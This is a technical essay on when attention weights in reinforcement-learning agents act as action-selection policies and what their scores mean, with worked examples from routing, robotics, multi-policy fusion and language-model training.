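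The location in this system is a pair of coordinates, so the system does not score a list of places. Mnih and colleagues also tried a discrete set of locations, but found it hard to learn a policy over more than 25.

*Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) describes a network that writes captions for images. Before each word, the network assigns softmax weights to the regions of the image. In the soft version, it takes the weighted average of the region vectors. In the hard version, it uses the weights as probabilities to sample one region, and uses only that region's vector. The reward in the hard version is the log-probability of the correct caption given the sampled regions. To reduce noise in the gradient estimates, Xu and colleagues subtracted a moving-average baseline, added an entropy bonus and, for half the images, replaced the sampled vector with the weighted average.

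In both versions, a separate output layer chooses the word, using the region vector, the state of the recurrent network and the previous word. Even if the sampled region contains a dog, the next word could be "dog", "brown" or "running".

The soft blend is the average of the vectors that hard attention would sample. Xu and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, passing this average forward gives the average of the outputs the network would produce from the sampled vectors. The approximation can fail when the later layers are far from linear. With the target of (5, 5), the average vector equals the target even though none of the sampled vectors do.

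Whether a glimpse counts as an external action depends on where the environment begins. Moving a glimpse across a stored image changes only what the network reads, but if the same output turned a physical camera, the agent would be acting in the world. The satellite system VISTA is an example of such external action, because its agent's task is to aim a sensor.

### Weights over whole policies

Chiu, Tuan and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Attention-Based Multi-Policy Fusion for Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply attention to a list of policies. Their network, KIAN, combines one policy that it learns itself with several that it receives from outside, such as short hand-written programs for picking up a key or moving towards a goal. Every policy has a learned key, and the state supplies the query. With softmax weights w(j), the combined policy for discrete actions is

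π(a | s) = Σ w(j) πⱼ(a | s)

Suppose the first of two policies has a weight of 0.6 and goes left 90% of the time, and the second has a weight of 0.4 and goes left 20% of the time. The agent goes left with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. Neither weight is the probability of an action. For continuous actions, such as robot movements, KIAN samples one policy by its weight and then samples a movement from that policy. The weights alone would determine the action only if each policy always gave the same action in a given state.

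This extra layer of choice creates a problem that a plain action head does not have. An entropy bonus on the combined policy favours whichever policy spreads its probability most widely, whether or not it is useful. Chiu and colleagues call this entropy imbalance. The agent tends to rely on its own untrained policy, which is close to random, and neglects the less random outside policies. For discrete actions, they counter this with a factor that adjusts how uniform the outside policies are. In continuous control, KIAN without a correction for the imbalance did worse on some tasks than learning with no outside policies.

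Keys make the list easy to extend, because a new policy needs only a new key. An older method, A2T, also weights policies, but its network has one output per policy and needs substantial retraining when the list changes. After training on a 5-by-5 grid, KIAN scored 0.93 on a 16-by-16 grid, compared with 0.51 for A2T and 0.45 for ordinary reinforcement learning. But another method, KoGuN, did better than KIAN in a robot task that involves sliding an object to a distant goal. Chiu and colleagues warn that efficiency may fall when the list contains many irrelevant policies.

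### Attention among the parts of an action

Some actions have many parts that the agent carries out at once, such as setting the signals at every junction in a road network. *SAINT* (Landers, Killian and colleagues, 2026) represents each part, or sub-action, as a vector. It adjusts these vectors to the current state and passes them through attention layers, so the vector for one junction can include information from the others. A separate small network for each sub-action then outputs the logits of its possible settings.

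A large weight from junction A to junction B means that A's vector draws heavily on B's. The weight does not favour either junction, because the agent sets the signals at both instead of choosing between them.

Landers and colleagues tested SAINT in a navigation task in which some combinations of movements lead into pits. With about 4 million possible combinations, its average reward was −14.4, compared with −28.0 for a policy that chose the sub-actions in a fixed order and −36.6 for one without attention among the sub-actions. With about 16,000 combinations, SAINT and the fixed-order policy tied at −8.3. Attention made each training run slower, but in a traffic task SAINT took 1,089 seconds to match the final performance that the policy without attention reached in 3,936 seconds.

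Once SAINT's network has computed the vectors, it samples every sub-action independently. It therefore cannot represent a policy that picks left-left half the time and right-right the other half, without ever mixing them. Landers and colleagues state that separate output distributions lose no modelling capacity because each vector already contains information about the others, but this limit makes their claim too strong. SAINT can still coordinate sub-actions by making one good combination nearly certain, which is often enough. The policy without attention also gives each sub-action its own distribution in the current state, so SAINT's gains probably come from easier learning rather than a richer form of policy.

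### Attention as a "policy" inside language models

When reinforcement learning trains a language model, the actions are usually the tokens (words or word fragments) the model writes. Recent work has also called the model's internal attention a policy, which makes it harder to distinguish attention that chooses actions from attention that only reads.

Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Attention Learning*, train a model that answers questions about images and videos. For each token the model writes, they take the attention weights of the last layer, average them over its parallel attention heads, and obtain a distribution p over everything that came before: the question, the image or video, and the answer so far. They call this an information-gathering policy. Their method adds the following term to the ordinary training loss:

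A · D(p, p_old)

Here A is the advantage of the whole response, p_old is the attention distribution when the model wrote it, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of how far apart two distributions are. Minimising the term keeps attention close to the old pattern after a good response and pushes it away after a poor one.

This differs from a policy gradient in two ways. First, the model never samples a position from p, so there is no chosen position to make more probable. Second, after a good response, the term is already at its minimum when p equals p_old. It can restore a successful pattern that other updates have disturbed, but unlike a policy gradient, it cannot strengthen the pattern beyond its old level. By Li and colleagues' gradient formula, the term has no effect on the first update after the model writes its responses, because p and p_old are still the same.

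The baseline was GRPO, a method that compares several responses to the same question and rewards only the text. The attention term improved on it in all eight image benchmarks and six of seven video benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Original model | GRPO | With the attention term |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* (details in large images) | 70.7 | 68.6 | 73.3 |
| ChartQA (reading charts) | 84.0 | 81.7 | 86.4 |
| NExT-QA (events in videos) | 73.7 | 70.7 | 74.1 |
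| Video-MMMU (learning from expert videos) | 47.6 | 49.7 | 48.6 |

GRPO alone left the model worse than the original on six of the eight image benchmarks, so much of the attention term's gain over GRPO comes from avoiding that damage. This is consistent with the term preserving useful attention patterns. The model trained with the attention term also beat the original on all eight benchmarks. These are single scores with no measure of variation between training runs, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

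Two other methods keep the next token as the action and use attention to decide how strongly to reward text. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses attention patterns to rescale the advantage of each token. Han and colleagues train a separate model to score a response from its internal states and attention maps, and add the score to the advantage. Their method raised the share of mathematics problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts by an average of 2.88 percentage points.

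AttCal comes closer to a real policy over inputs. Liu (2026), in *Calibrating Transformer Attention via Task-Space Sensitivity Feedback*, trains text classifiers by sampling tokens to delete, using the attention weights as probabilities. The reward is how far the deletion moves a task-trained representation of the text, minus a penalty if the classification loss rises. REINFORCE then increases the attention weights of tokens whose removal earned a high reward. The method updates only the projection matrices in the language model's attention layers.

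During training, these weights do select an action, which is to delete a token. The finished classifier deletes no tokens when it labels a text. The weights again only mix value vectors, and a later layer produces the label.

Accuracy on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, rose from 75.2% to 84.0% with Llama3-8B, but only from 86.3% to 87.2% with Qwen3-8B. An ablation on a smaller model, RoBERTa-base, separates the effect of the attention updates from that of the deletions. Accuracy on news articles was 83.1% with ordinary training, 83.3% with attention-guided deletions but fixed attention parameters, and 84.8% with the full method. Elsewhere Liu reports 92.1% for the full method with the same base model and dataset, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

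### A test for any set of weights

A design's attention weights are its policy if drawing one item from them is enough to determine the external action. In a pointer network for routing, for example, the agent travels to whichever city it draws. A fixed rule may still translate the item into a command. The weights are not the policy if a learned layer or another random draw can still lead to different actions once the item is drawn.

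Some actions have several parts, and the test applies to each part separately because attention may determine one and not another. When a StarCraft II agent uses its attention weights to sample which unit receives an order, the weights are the policy for choosing the unit but not for choosing the order.

Whether attention chooses or only reads does not depend on where the attention layer sits in the network. Some screen agents use a fixed rule to turn attention weights inside a language model directly into a click location, which makes those weights an output. The role of attention can also change between training and use, as it does for AttCal, so the test should be applied to the system as it runs when it makes the decision in question.

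## Whether the score measures salience, relevance or value

When an agent draws its action from attention weights, each option's score sets how likely the agent is to choose it. It is tempting to take the score for something more, and there are three candidates:

- **Salience** is how strongly an input stands out to the network or influences it, whether or not the agent should choose it.
- **Relevance** is how well an item matches what the query represents.
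- **Value** is the action value Q(s, a), or how much reward to expect after taking the action.

A score cannot measure both salience and value. For a driver, a child running into the road is highly salient, but steering towards the child has a very low value.

### Relevance to a learned query

"Relevance" most closely describes the arithmetic, since the score compares a query with a key. *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025) uses the word this way. Its agent predicts several actions ahead at every step, so it has several candidate actions for the present moment, each predicted at a different time. One network turns the current state and the candidates into a query, and another turns each candidate into a key. A candidate's "relevance" is the cosine similarity between its key and the query.

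Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors, but the dot product, which most attention heads use, also depends on their lengths. For the query (2, 1), the keys (1, 0) and (3, 0) point in the same direction, but their dot products are 2 and 6. With a softmax over these scores, the agent would choose the second key about 55 times as often as the first.

Training also determines what the query represents, adjusting it and the keys so that options that lead to more reward get higher scores. "Relevant" here means little more than "worth choosing, based on the rewards seen in training", so relevance largely reduces to value.

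### Scores as log-odds

Dividing one softmax probability by another cancels the sum they share, which leaves

log(π(a) / π(b)) = z(a) − z(b)

The gap between two scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds between the two options. A gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a gap of 2 means about 7.4 to 1.

A score is meaningful only relative to the other scores in the same state. In a head without clipping, adding the same vector to every key shifts every score in the state by the same amount and leaves the policy unchanged. The policy gradient does not favor one shift over another, so an option that scores 3 in one state is not necessarily better than an option that scores 1 in another.

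An agent that needs to know how good its situation is must compute this separately from the attention scores. In VISTA, the satellite-tracking system, Leiva-Vélez and colleagues estimate the value of the state from the network's recurrent state, using separate parameters and none of the satellites' scores.

### When a score is an action value

With an entropy bonus, the gaps between scores can acquire a definite meaning. The reward pushes the score of option i by π(i)A(i) on average, and a bonus of strength τ pushes it by τπ(i)(−log π(i) − H). If every option has its own independent score, training comes to rest only where the two pushes cancel for each of them:

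A(i) = τ(log π(i) + H)

The advantage A(i) is Q(i) − V, and V and H are the same for all options in a state. Rearranging gives

z(i) = Q(i)/τ + a constant for the state

or, equivalently, a policy proportional to exp(Q/τ). O'Donoghue, Munos and colleagues (2016), in *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning*, derive this identity.

In the earlier example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and τ = 0.1, the best policy chose the first two actions 73% and 27% of the time. The log-odds between them are 1, and multiplying by τ gives 0.1, the difference between their rewards.

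If the agent has a critic that supplies V, the identity also gives an estimate of the action values themselves, τ(log π(i) + H) + V. O'Donoghue and colleagues applied Q-learning updates to this estimate, using stored experience, alongside the ordinary policy gradient. Across the full set of Atari games, the combination performed better than a standard actor-critic method or Q-learning alone. The estimate was evidently good enough to help training, although game scores do not measure its accuracy.

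An attention head meets the conditions for the identity only approximately. Its scores share parameters, so the pushes on those parameters can add up to zero even when the pushes on individual options do not. O'Donoghue and colleagues expect the identity to fail in this case, though it may hold roughly if the network is flexible enough. Clipping also limits the differences in value that the scores can represent. If scores must lie between −10 and 10, they can differ by at most 20, so at τ = 0.01 they cannot represent a difference in value of more than 0.2.

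The gap between two scores measures a difference in value only if the policy has also finished learning. *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that state values, action values and probabilities agree for every action exactly when the policy is optimal under the entropy bonus. Before then, the gap depends on how far training has moved each score as well as on what the options are worth.

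Even after training, which value the score reflects depends on how the algorithm counts the entropy bonus. In algorithms that count only the entropy of the current choice, Q is the ordinary expected reward under the policy that training reached. *Implicit Policy for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that there may be several policies where training can settle, so Q may be the value of a policy that is not the best one.

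Other algorithms also reward the entropy of later choices, and Q then includes those future bonuses. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, sets out this version, in which the value of a state is

V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

Suppose two actions lead to the same reward, but the first leaves the agent ten equally good actions to choose from and the second leaves only one. Without discounting, the first action's Q is higher by τ log 10, and the agent takes it ten times as often. The gap between their scores, log 10 or about 2.3, comes entirely from the number of actions available afterward.

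Doubling both the rewards and the temperature τ gives the same policy, so, as Pitis notes, we cannot separate the scale of the rewards from the temperature by observing choices alone. Someone who sees only the scores can rank the options if all these conditions hold, but cannot tell how large the rewards are.

If training penalises departures from a reference policy π₀, as it commonly does for language models, the score also depends on that policy. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) analyses this more general objective, for which the best policy is proportional to π₀ exp(Q/τ). The score is then Q/τ + log π₀ plus a constant. If two options are equally valuable but the reference policy chooses them 90% and 10% of the time, their scores differ by 2.2. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sends several clicks in one batch.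 The agent may do this because batches lead to better outcomes or because the reference policy already favoured them, and its probabilities do not distinguish the two.

### Without the bonus, the gaps keep growing

If there is no bonus and one option is best, the optimal policy always chooses it. A softmax gives every option with a finite score some probability, so it can only approach this policy. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) notes that no finite parameters are then optimal. The policy converges only as some scores go to infinity.

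Suppose there are two options whose values differ by Δ. The average gradient is Δπ(1)π(2) for the better option's score and −Δπ(1)π(2) for the other's. The gap between the scores therefore grows at a rate of 2Δπ(1)π(2), which falls as the second option becomes rare but never reaches zero. The table gives the gap by training time, which is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, for exact gradients, very small steps and equal starting scores.

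| Difference in value | Gap at time 100 | Gap at time 10,000 | Final gap with a bonus of τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.24 | 9.90 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 2.69 | 7.59 | 1 |

Without the bonus, the gap depends only on the product of the difference in value, Δ, and the training time, so a small difference with long training can produce a larger gap than a big difference with short training (7.59 against 5.24). With the bonus, a tenfold difference in value gives a tenfold difference in the final gap.

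The score also grows slowly when rewards are noisy. Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, study problems with a single state and random rewards, in continuous time. They prove that if there is only one best option, the policy converges to it at any constant learning rate. The expected score of that option grows no faster than the logarithm of the training time.

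Until the policy has converged, even the order of the scores can be wrong. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) describes a case in which the second-best option is only slightly worse than the best and all the others are much worse. If the learning rate is too large for this small difference, the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of steps, even over long runs. Jia and Ouyang's guarantee still applies, but it sets no limit on how long convergence takes. With a small enough learning rate and equal starting scores, Lattimore proves that, with high probability, no worse option's score ever gets more than 1 ahead of a best one's, though a lead of 1 still makes the policy 2.7 times as likely to choose the worse option.

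### A predator with 4% of the weight

An object can be salient, in that it determines what the agent does, without being something the agent should choose. Suppose an agent in a simple game picks an object to approach. There is food nearby and food further away, and in some rounds a predator stands next to the nearby food. The encoder has attention layers, so the vector for the nearby food can include information about the predator.

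| | Near food | Far food | Predator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without the predator | 3 | 1 | – |
| Probability without the predator | 0.881 | 0.119 | – |
| Score with the predator | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Probability with the predator | 0.114 | 0.844 | 0.042 |
| Probability with the predator present but masked | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0 |

The exponentials of −1, 1 and −2 are 0.368, 2.718 and 0.135, which add up to 3.221. Dividing each by the total gives 0.114, 0.844 and 0.042. Without the predator, the exponentials of 3 and 1 are 20.086 and 2.718, and the probabilities are 0.881 and 0.119.

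The agent now heads for the far food in 84% of cases instead of 12%. The predator causes this whole change, although its attention weight is only 0.042. It lowers the near food's score from 3 to −1, which changes the odds from 7.4:1 in favour of the near food to 7.4:1 against it.

The far food has the largest weight, but its score is 1 in both scenes. Its probability rises only because the alternative has become worse. A reader who read the weights as importance would conclude that the far food drove the decision and that the predator hardly mattered.

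The predator is both an option the agent could approach and an input that affects the other scores. Masking it sets its weight to exactly zero but leaves its influence on the choice between the two foods unchanged. The softmax then multiplies the remaining probabilities by 1/(1 − 0.042), or about 1.044, and the far food's probability rises from 0.844 to 0.881. Removing the predator from the scene and running the encoder again lowers the far food's probability to 0.119.

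Pitis proposes separating these two roles by checking whether the odds between two actions change when other actions appear or disappear. A softmax keeps those odds constant if the two actions' scores stay the same, as they do here under masking. When the predator leaves, approaching the near food becomes safe, so the odds change because the scores have changed, even though the softmax rule is the same.

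The scores can also be good values. Suppose τ = 0.5 and training with a bonus has made every score equal to Q/τ, with no added constant. The near food is then worth 1.5 without the predator and −0.5 with it, the far food is worth 0.5 in both cases, and approaching the predator is worth −1. These values are sensible, and the predator's low score correctly reflects how bad it would be to approach it.

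Under the same assumptions, the weight also measures how much the value of the state falls when an option is removed from the list. Pitis shows that this drop is −τ log(1 − π) when the value includes the entropy bonus. Removing the option of approaching the predator would lower the value by about 0.02, and removing the far food as an option would lower it by about 0.93. If the predator itself disappeared, the value would rise by about 0.98, from 0.58 to 1.56. A weight at the output can thus measure the value of having an option available, which is very different from how much the object's presence matters.

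### From high attention to importance

The usual inference from attention to importance runs as follows:

1. An item's attention weight is its share in what the layer produces.
2. An input affects the decision only through the item that represents it.
3. Therefore, an input with a high weight affects the decision strongly, and one with a low weight affects it little.

The first premise is true of an attention action head, because the layer outputs a probability distribution and an option's weight is its probability. The second premise is false, because the predator affects the decision mainly through the near food's score, and inputs can also change every score at once by changing the query.

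If the second premise held, and each score depended only on its own option and a fixed query, removing a low-weight option would have a small effect. Removing an option with a weight of 0.042 would move 0.042 of the probability to the others. Altering the option could still have a large effect. If the designers replaced the predator with food that scored 3 and the other scores stayed the same, that option's probability would rise from 0.042 to 0.867.

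Heads that satisfy the second premise often perform poorly, because how good an option is usually depends on what else is present. In the routing model of Kool and colleagues, the encoder layers let cities affect one another's vectors. These layers made the tours shorter, but they also break the link between an option's weight and its influence.

For internal attention, the first premise is doubtful as well, because an item's share of the output also depends on its value vector.

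### Designs that build values into the scores

Some designs use action values to compute the scores instead of relying on training to bring the two together. The Pointer Q-Network, which Barro (2024), in *Pointer Networks with Q-Learning for Combinatorial Optimization*, applies to the travelling salesman problem, keeps the additive attention score u of the first pointer networks and trains a second network to estimate Q for each city. It then divides each city's attention score by a temperature of its own, 1/Q. This amounts to multiplying the two numbers:

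π(a | s) = exp(u(a) · Q(a)) / Σ exp(u(b) · Q(b))

The product of the attention score and the Q-value measures neither match nor value. When a city's attention score is negative, a higher Q-value makes the agent less likely to choose it. If two cities both have an attention score of −1 and their Q-values are 5 and 1, the products are −5 and −1, and the agent picks the more valuable city only 1.8% of the time. Adding a constant to every attention score, which has no effect in an ordinary softmax, can also change the probabilities here. Attention scores of 2 and 1 with Q-values of 1 and 2 give a tie, but adding 1 to both attention scores changes the products to 3 and 4.

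Barro compared this network with an ordinary pointer network and with LKH, a specialised route-planning heuristic. A shorter tour is better:

| Test | Pointer Q-Network | Pointer network | LKH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cities | 3.86 | 4.20 | 3.57 |
| 20 cities, after training with distances altered by up to 10% | 4.76 | 7.30 | 3.93 |
| 50 cities | 6.34 | 6.70 | 6.09 |

The combined network did better in all three tests, but the training sets contained only 5 maps of 20 cities and 12 maps of 50, whereas Vinyals and colleagues had used a million examples. The ordinary pointer network may have been badly trained on so little data, so the results do not show whether multiplying by Q would help a well-trained head.

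A more direct approach is to train the score to equal the action value. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) does this for a language model that finds paths through a graph. Q-learning adjusts the model's logits towards the reward that follows each step. Because the target is an amount of reward, this training determines the overall level of the scores as well as the differences between them. The same method could train a pointer head.

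*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a proof that ordinary next-word training on near-optimal demonstrations already produces a language model whose logits are values for a reward inferred from those demonstrations. By the same reasoning, the scores of a pointer network that imitates a solver's tours would be values for whatever reward best explains those tours, which need not be their length.

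Mo, Zhao and Kong (2026), in *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control*, built a Transformer whose attention scores are action values, but the attention weights do not choose the agent's action. The network performs a step of Q-learning on data in its input. Q-learning moves the estimate for an action towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, so it must find the highest value among that state's actions.

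The input holds the observed transitions, a vector for each candidate action in each next state, and the parameters w of the current value estimate. In the first layer, each transition attends only to the candidate actions in its own next state. The score of a candidate with feature vector φ is

wᵀφ / τ = Q/τ

Softmax turns these scores into weights, and the layer outputs the weighted average of the candidates' features. Multiplying this average by w gives the weighted average of their Q-values, which is close to the maximum at low temperatures. For Q-values of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.973 at τ = 0.1 and almost exactly 1 at τ = 0.01. A second attention layer uses the result to compute the updated parameters.

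Mo and colleagues proved that this network performs the softened Q-learning update exactly. They then trained networks of the same form on 46.4 million random tasks, each with 9 states and 4 actions, and supervised only the final output. At τ = 0.2, the factor that multiplies the Q-values in the attention scores approached its predicted value of 1/τ, and the highest-scoring candidate was almost always the one Q-learning would pick.

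In a further experiment with fewer parameters and 20.48 million tasks per network, the learned factor fell short of 1/τ at low temperatures. The theory predicts that training is harder at these temperatures, because the worst-case number of training steps close to a solution grows as 1/τ⁵. Halving the temperature therefore multiplies that number by 32.

These weights are internal attention because they mix feature vectors, and the network outputs a new value estimate instead of an action. An action head trained without an entropy bonus is the reverse case, since its weights are the action choice but its scores are not values. The scores in Mo and colleagues' network are only as good as the input estimate w, which was random in their training tasks.

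In language models without such a design, attention is less closely linked to value. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, gave models several earlier answers to a question, each with a rating, and asked for a better one. They show that attention weights could in principle be a softmax of the ratings. In five open models, the rank correlation between an answer's rating and the attention it received was between 0.29 and 0.43, averaged over all layers and heads, and reached 0.71 in one model's most strongly correlated layer. Higher-rated answers tended to receive more attention, but with correlations at these levels, many still received less than lower-rated ones.

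## What the head assumes about the options

An attention action head can choose only from the list of options it receives, and its scoring method relies on assumptions about that list. Each option must already have a vector, and comparing that vector with a query must be enough to rank the option. Other options can affect an option's probability only through the softmax total. The list should also be about as long as the lists in training. Each of these assumptions fails in some real problems, though some fail more often than others.

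### Where the options come from

A pointer head can only score options from a list it is given. In routing, the list is the cities on the map, and in a strategy game it is the units in play. A robot arm's next movement is a set of continuous numbers with no ready-made list of options, so candidate movements have to be generated before the head can score them.

In *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking*, a separate base policy trained on human demonstrations predicts several of the robot's movements ahead at every step. The robot controller keeps up to eight candidates for the current step, each predicted at a different step, and an attention head picks one. The newest candidate is based on the latest sensor readings, while the older ones continue a plan the robot has already begun.

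The base policy stays frozen during training. Reinforcement learning adjusts only the selector, with a reward when the robot completes a task or a stage of it. In one simulated task, the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. The simplest base policy succeeded in 33.0% of attempts when it carried out eight movements before making a new prediction, and in 0.2% when it made a new prediction at every step and used only the first movement. When the attention head chose among the same policy's predictions, the success rate was 88.2%.

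The choice can't be better than the best candidate, so the variety of the candidates matters. Suppose each of eight candidates has a 20% chance of being a good movement. If these chances are independent, the list contains a good movement 83% of the time. If all eight candidates share the same mistakes, the chance stays at 20%. In an ablation, the selector succeeded much less often when the base policy had predicted all the candidates from a single observation than when the candidates came from different moments.

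The base policy still limits selection. On a task that involves attaching a table leg, retraining the simplest base policy with reinforcement learning reached 83.7%, compared with 74.4% for selection, presumably because retraining can produce movements that were not among the candidates. Retraining is also riskier, and on the block-pushing task it ended at 2.1%. Adding a learned correction to the selected movement addresses the limit, because the final movement then need not be one of the candidates. In simulation, selection with correction did better than either alone. On a physical robot, selection alone did not complete the task reliably, and the combination did markedly better than correction alone.

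A head also always selects something from the list, because softmax weights sum to one however low the scores are. If every candidate may be bad, the list needs an extra entry for choosing none of them, such as VISTA's "hold" action.

### An option that can never win

Suppose four options have these fixed keys:

- A: (1, 0)
- B: (−1, 0)
- C: (0, 1)
- D: (0, 0.2)

No query makes D the top choice. For a query (a, b), the dot products for A, B, C and D are a, −a, b and 0.2b. If b is positive, C scores higher than D. If b is zero or negative, D scores at most zero, while either A or B scores at least zero.

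D's key equals 0.4A + 0.4B + 0.2C, so it lies inside the triangle with corners A, B and C. Its score is therefore the same weighted average of the other three scores and cannot exceed the highest of them. The same limit applies to any key inside the convex hull of the others.

D's probability can still reach about 0.26, with the query (0, −0.69), which gives A and B about 0.30 each. An agent that samples during training will sometimes try D and may find that it is the best option. Training then raises D's score, but with these keys it cannot make D the most probable option. An agent that always takes the most probable option in testing will therefore never choose D. Clipping doesn't help, because tanh leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

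Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, looked for this problem in language and translation models, whose output layers have one fixed row of parameters for each token. Of the 150 public models they checked, 13 had tokens that could never score highest, and all 13 were translation models. The affected tokens were rare, and most were single characters or noise, so the effect on translations was probably small.

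The problem is uncommon because keys usually have many entries. Four keys with two entries each allow only 12 of the 24 possible rankings. With d entries per key, every ranking of up to d + 1 options is possible, unless the keys span fewer dimensions than they could. Under the same condition, a routing head with 128 entries per key can produce any ranking of up to 129 cities. Even in much longer lists, every option is usually reachable. For 10,000 random keys, Grivas and colleagues expected no unreachable options once the keys had more than about 30 entries. Trained keys are not random, however, and the 13 affected models had 512 entries per row.

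A bias, meaning a number added to an option's score whatever the query, can free D. One choice that works for any set of distinct keys is minus the squared length of the key. If the query is twice the key of option i, the score of option j is then

2kᵢ·kⱼ − |kⱼ|² = |kᵢ|² − |kᵢ − kⱼ|²

which is highest when j is i itself. For D the query is (0, 0.4), and the scores of A, B, C and D are −1, −1, −0.6 and 0.04. In an attention head the network would have to compute the bias from each option's vector, because the options change from one problem to the next. A bias that training sets freely offers no such guarantee, and all 13 of the affected translation models had one.

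Cosine similarity, which the robot controller uses, also avoids the limit because it treats every key as if it had a length of one. A point on a circle or sphere never lies inside the shape formed by other points on it, so each candidate can win unless another points in exactly the same direction. C and D point in the same direction, so they would always tie.

The additive score in the first pointer networks applies a tanh before summing, so it is not a weighted average either. Suppose three options are described by the numbers −1, 0 and 1. A dot product can never score the middle one highest, but the additive score tanh(h + 1) − tanh(h − 1), where h is the option's number, is 1.52 for the middle option and 0.96 for the other two.

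### Keys that stay fixed while the state changes

D's key could also move out of the triangle if the encoder ran again whenever the state changed. To save computation, most routing models compute the keys only once per map, as Kool and colleagues did. *Rethinking Constraint Awareness for Efficient State Embedding of Neural Routing Solver* (2026) describes a recent model that still computes them once. Masking partly helps. After the agent has visited A, the remaining keys form a triangle with D at one corner, and the query (1, −0.5) gives B, C and D scores of −1, −0.5 and −0.1. D can therefore still appear in the tour, but not while A, B and C are all available.

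Fixed keys also have to contain whatever will matter at any later step. After half the cities are gone, each remaining city's vector still includes information about the ones the agent has visited. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Light Decoder-based Solvers for Vehicle Routing Problems*, tested how much harm such leftover information does. They added 100 random customers to delivery problems with 100 customers, ran the encoder on all 200, and let the head choose only among the original 100. POMO, a model with fixed keys, produced routes 1.0% longer than a specialised solver's without the extra customers and 1.9% longer with them. For LEHD, a model that computes new vectors at every step, they passed the extra customers through all but the last layer, and the excess length rose from 3.6% to 13.0%.

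Fixed keys thus seem to hold information that is useful for many different remaining subproblems, while LEHD's vectors are specialised for the current step. Huang and colleagues concluded that the weak point of the fixed-key design is the query, the only part of the score that changes with the state. In the usual design, the state affects the query only by setting the weights of a mixture of city vectors. Huang and colleagues instead added the current state directly to the query and passed the result through another small network, which improved performance on problems larger than those in training.

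Before clipping, they also subtracted from each customer's score the logarithm of that customer's distance from the current location. This bias depends on the state and the option together, so the head no longer has to recover the distance from two separately computed vectors.

Computing new keys at every step is the more thorough fix, but it takes more computation. If each run of the encoder compares every pair of remaining cities, the total number of comparisons grows as n³ instead of n². *Attention, Filling in The Gaps for Generalization in Routing Problems* (2022) describes a compromise for delivery problems, in which the encoder runs again only when the vehicle returns to the depot.

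Despite these limits, scoring options by matching two vectors can work better than using a more flexible rule. *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* compares three selectors on the same candidates. On the block-pushing task with the simplest base policy, the query-and-key selector succeeded 88.2% of the time. A network that took the state, the whole list and one candidate as input and returned a score succeeded 76.9% of the time, and an ordinary output layer with one slot per candidate succeeded 58.5% of the time. The order was the same in the other three settings. With only eight candidates, ease of learning probably mattered more than the range of functions the selector could represent.

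### Copies and near-copies

Suppose options A and B have equal scores, so each has a probability of 1/2. If the list also includes an exact copy of A, all three scores are equal and B's probability falls to 1/3, even though the agent has no new action available.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce described this kind of choice rule in 1959. Under his choice axiom, the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. A rule satisfies the axiom if it gives each option a fixed positive number and chooses with probability proportional to that number. Softmax does this with exp(z), as long as each option's score z stays the same when the other options change.

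In the standard counterexample, a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. The city then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical to the red one. The axiom keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at 1:1, and the two buses are equally attractive, so each of the three options has a probability of 1/3. But adding a bus that differs only in colour should not make anyone give up driving, so a more plausible prediction is 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus.

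Duplicate options affect an agent that samples its actions, though not one that always takes the highest score. If a good option scores 2 points more than a poor one, a sampling agent picks the good option 88% of the time. With ten copies of the poor option on the list, it picks the good one only 42% of the time, so more than half its attempts during training would go to the same poor option.

An entropy bonus favors actions that have copies. If A and B earn the same reward and only A has a copy, the best policy under the bonus gives A and its copy a combined probability of 2/3. A would get the same probability without a copy if it earned an extra reward of τ log 2. Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a policy can spread its probability widely over actions that all lead to the same next state. They propose rewarding the entropy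 of the next state instead, so that a policy earns no extra bonus for spreading probability over actions with the same result.

The scores can also compensate for copies. If an option appears m times, subtracting log m from the score of each copy gives the copies together the same probability the option would have if it appeared once. For example, with two copies of A at −0.69 and B at 0, the exponentials are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, which matches the plausible prediction for the buses.

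A head that scores each option in isolation cannot make this correction because it cannot detect the copy. An encoder with attention layers makes the correction possible, since A's vector can change when a similar option joins the list. The odds between A and B then change, as they did for the two foods in the predator example, so the policy as a whole no longer follows Luce's axiom. In the robot controller, only the query depends on the whole list, so any correction has to come through the query.

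Training may not produce the correction even if the head is able to make it. Without an entropy bonus, the best policy puts all its probability on the best option, so there is no reward for getting the balance among the others right. Splitting the decision is more reliable. The agent first chooses between car and bus, then chooses which bus if it needs one, so adding a second bus no longer takes probability from the car. However, someone has to define the groups in advance.

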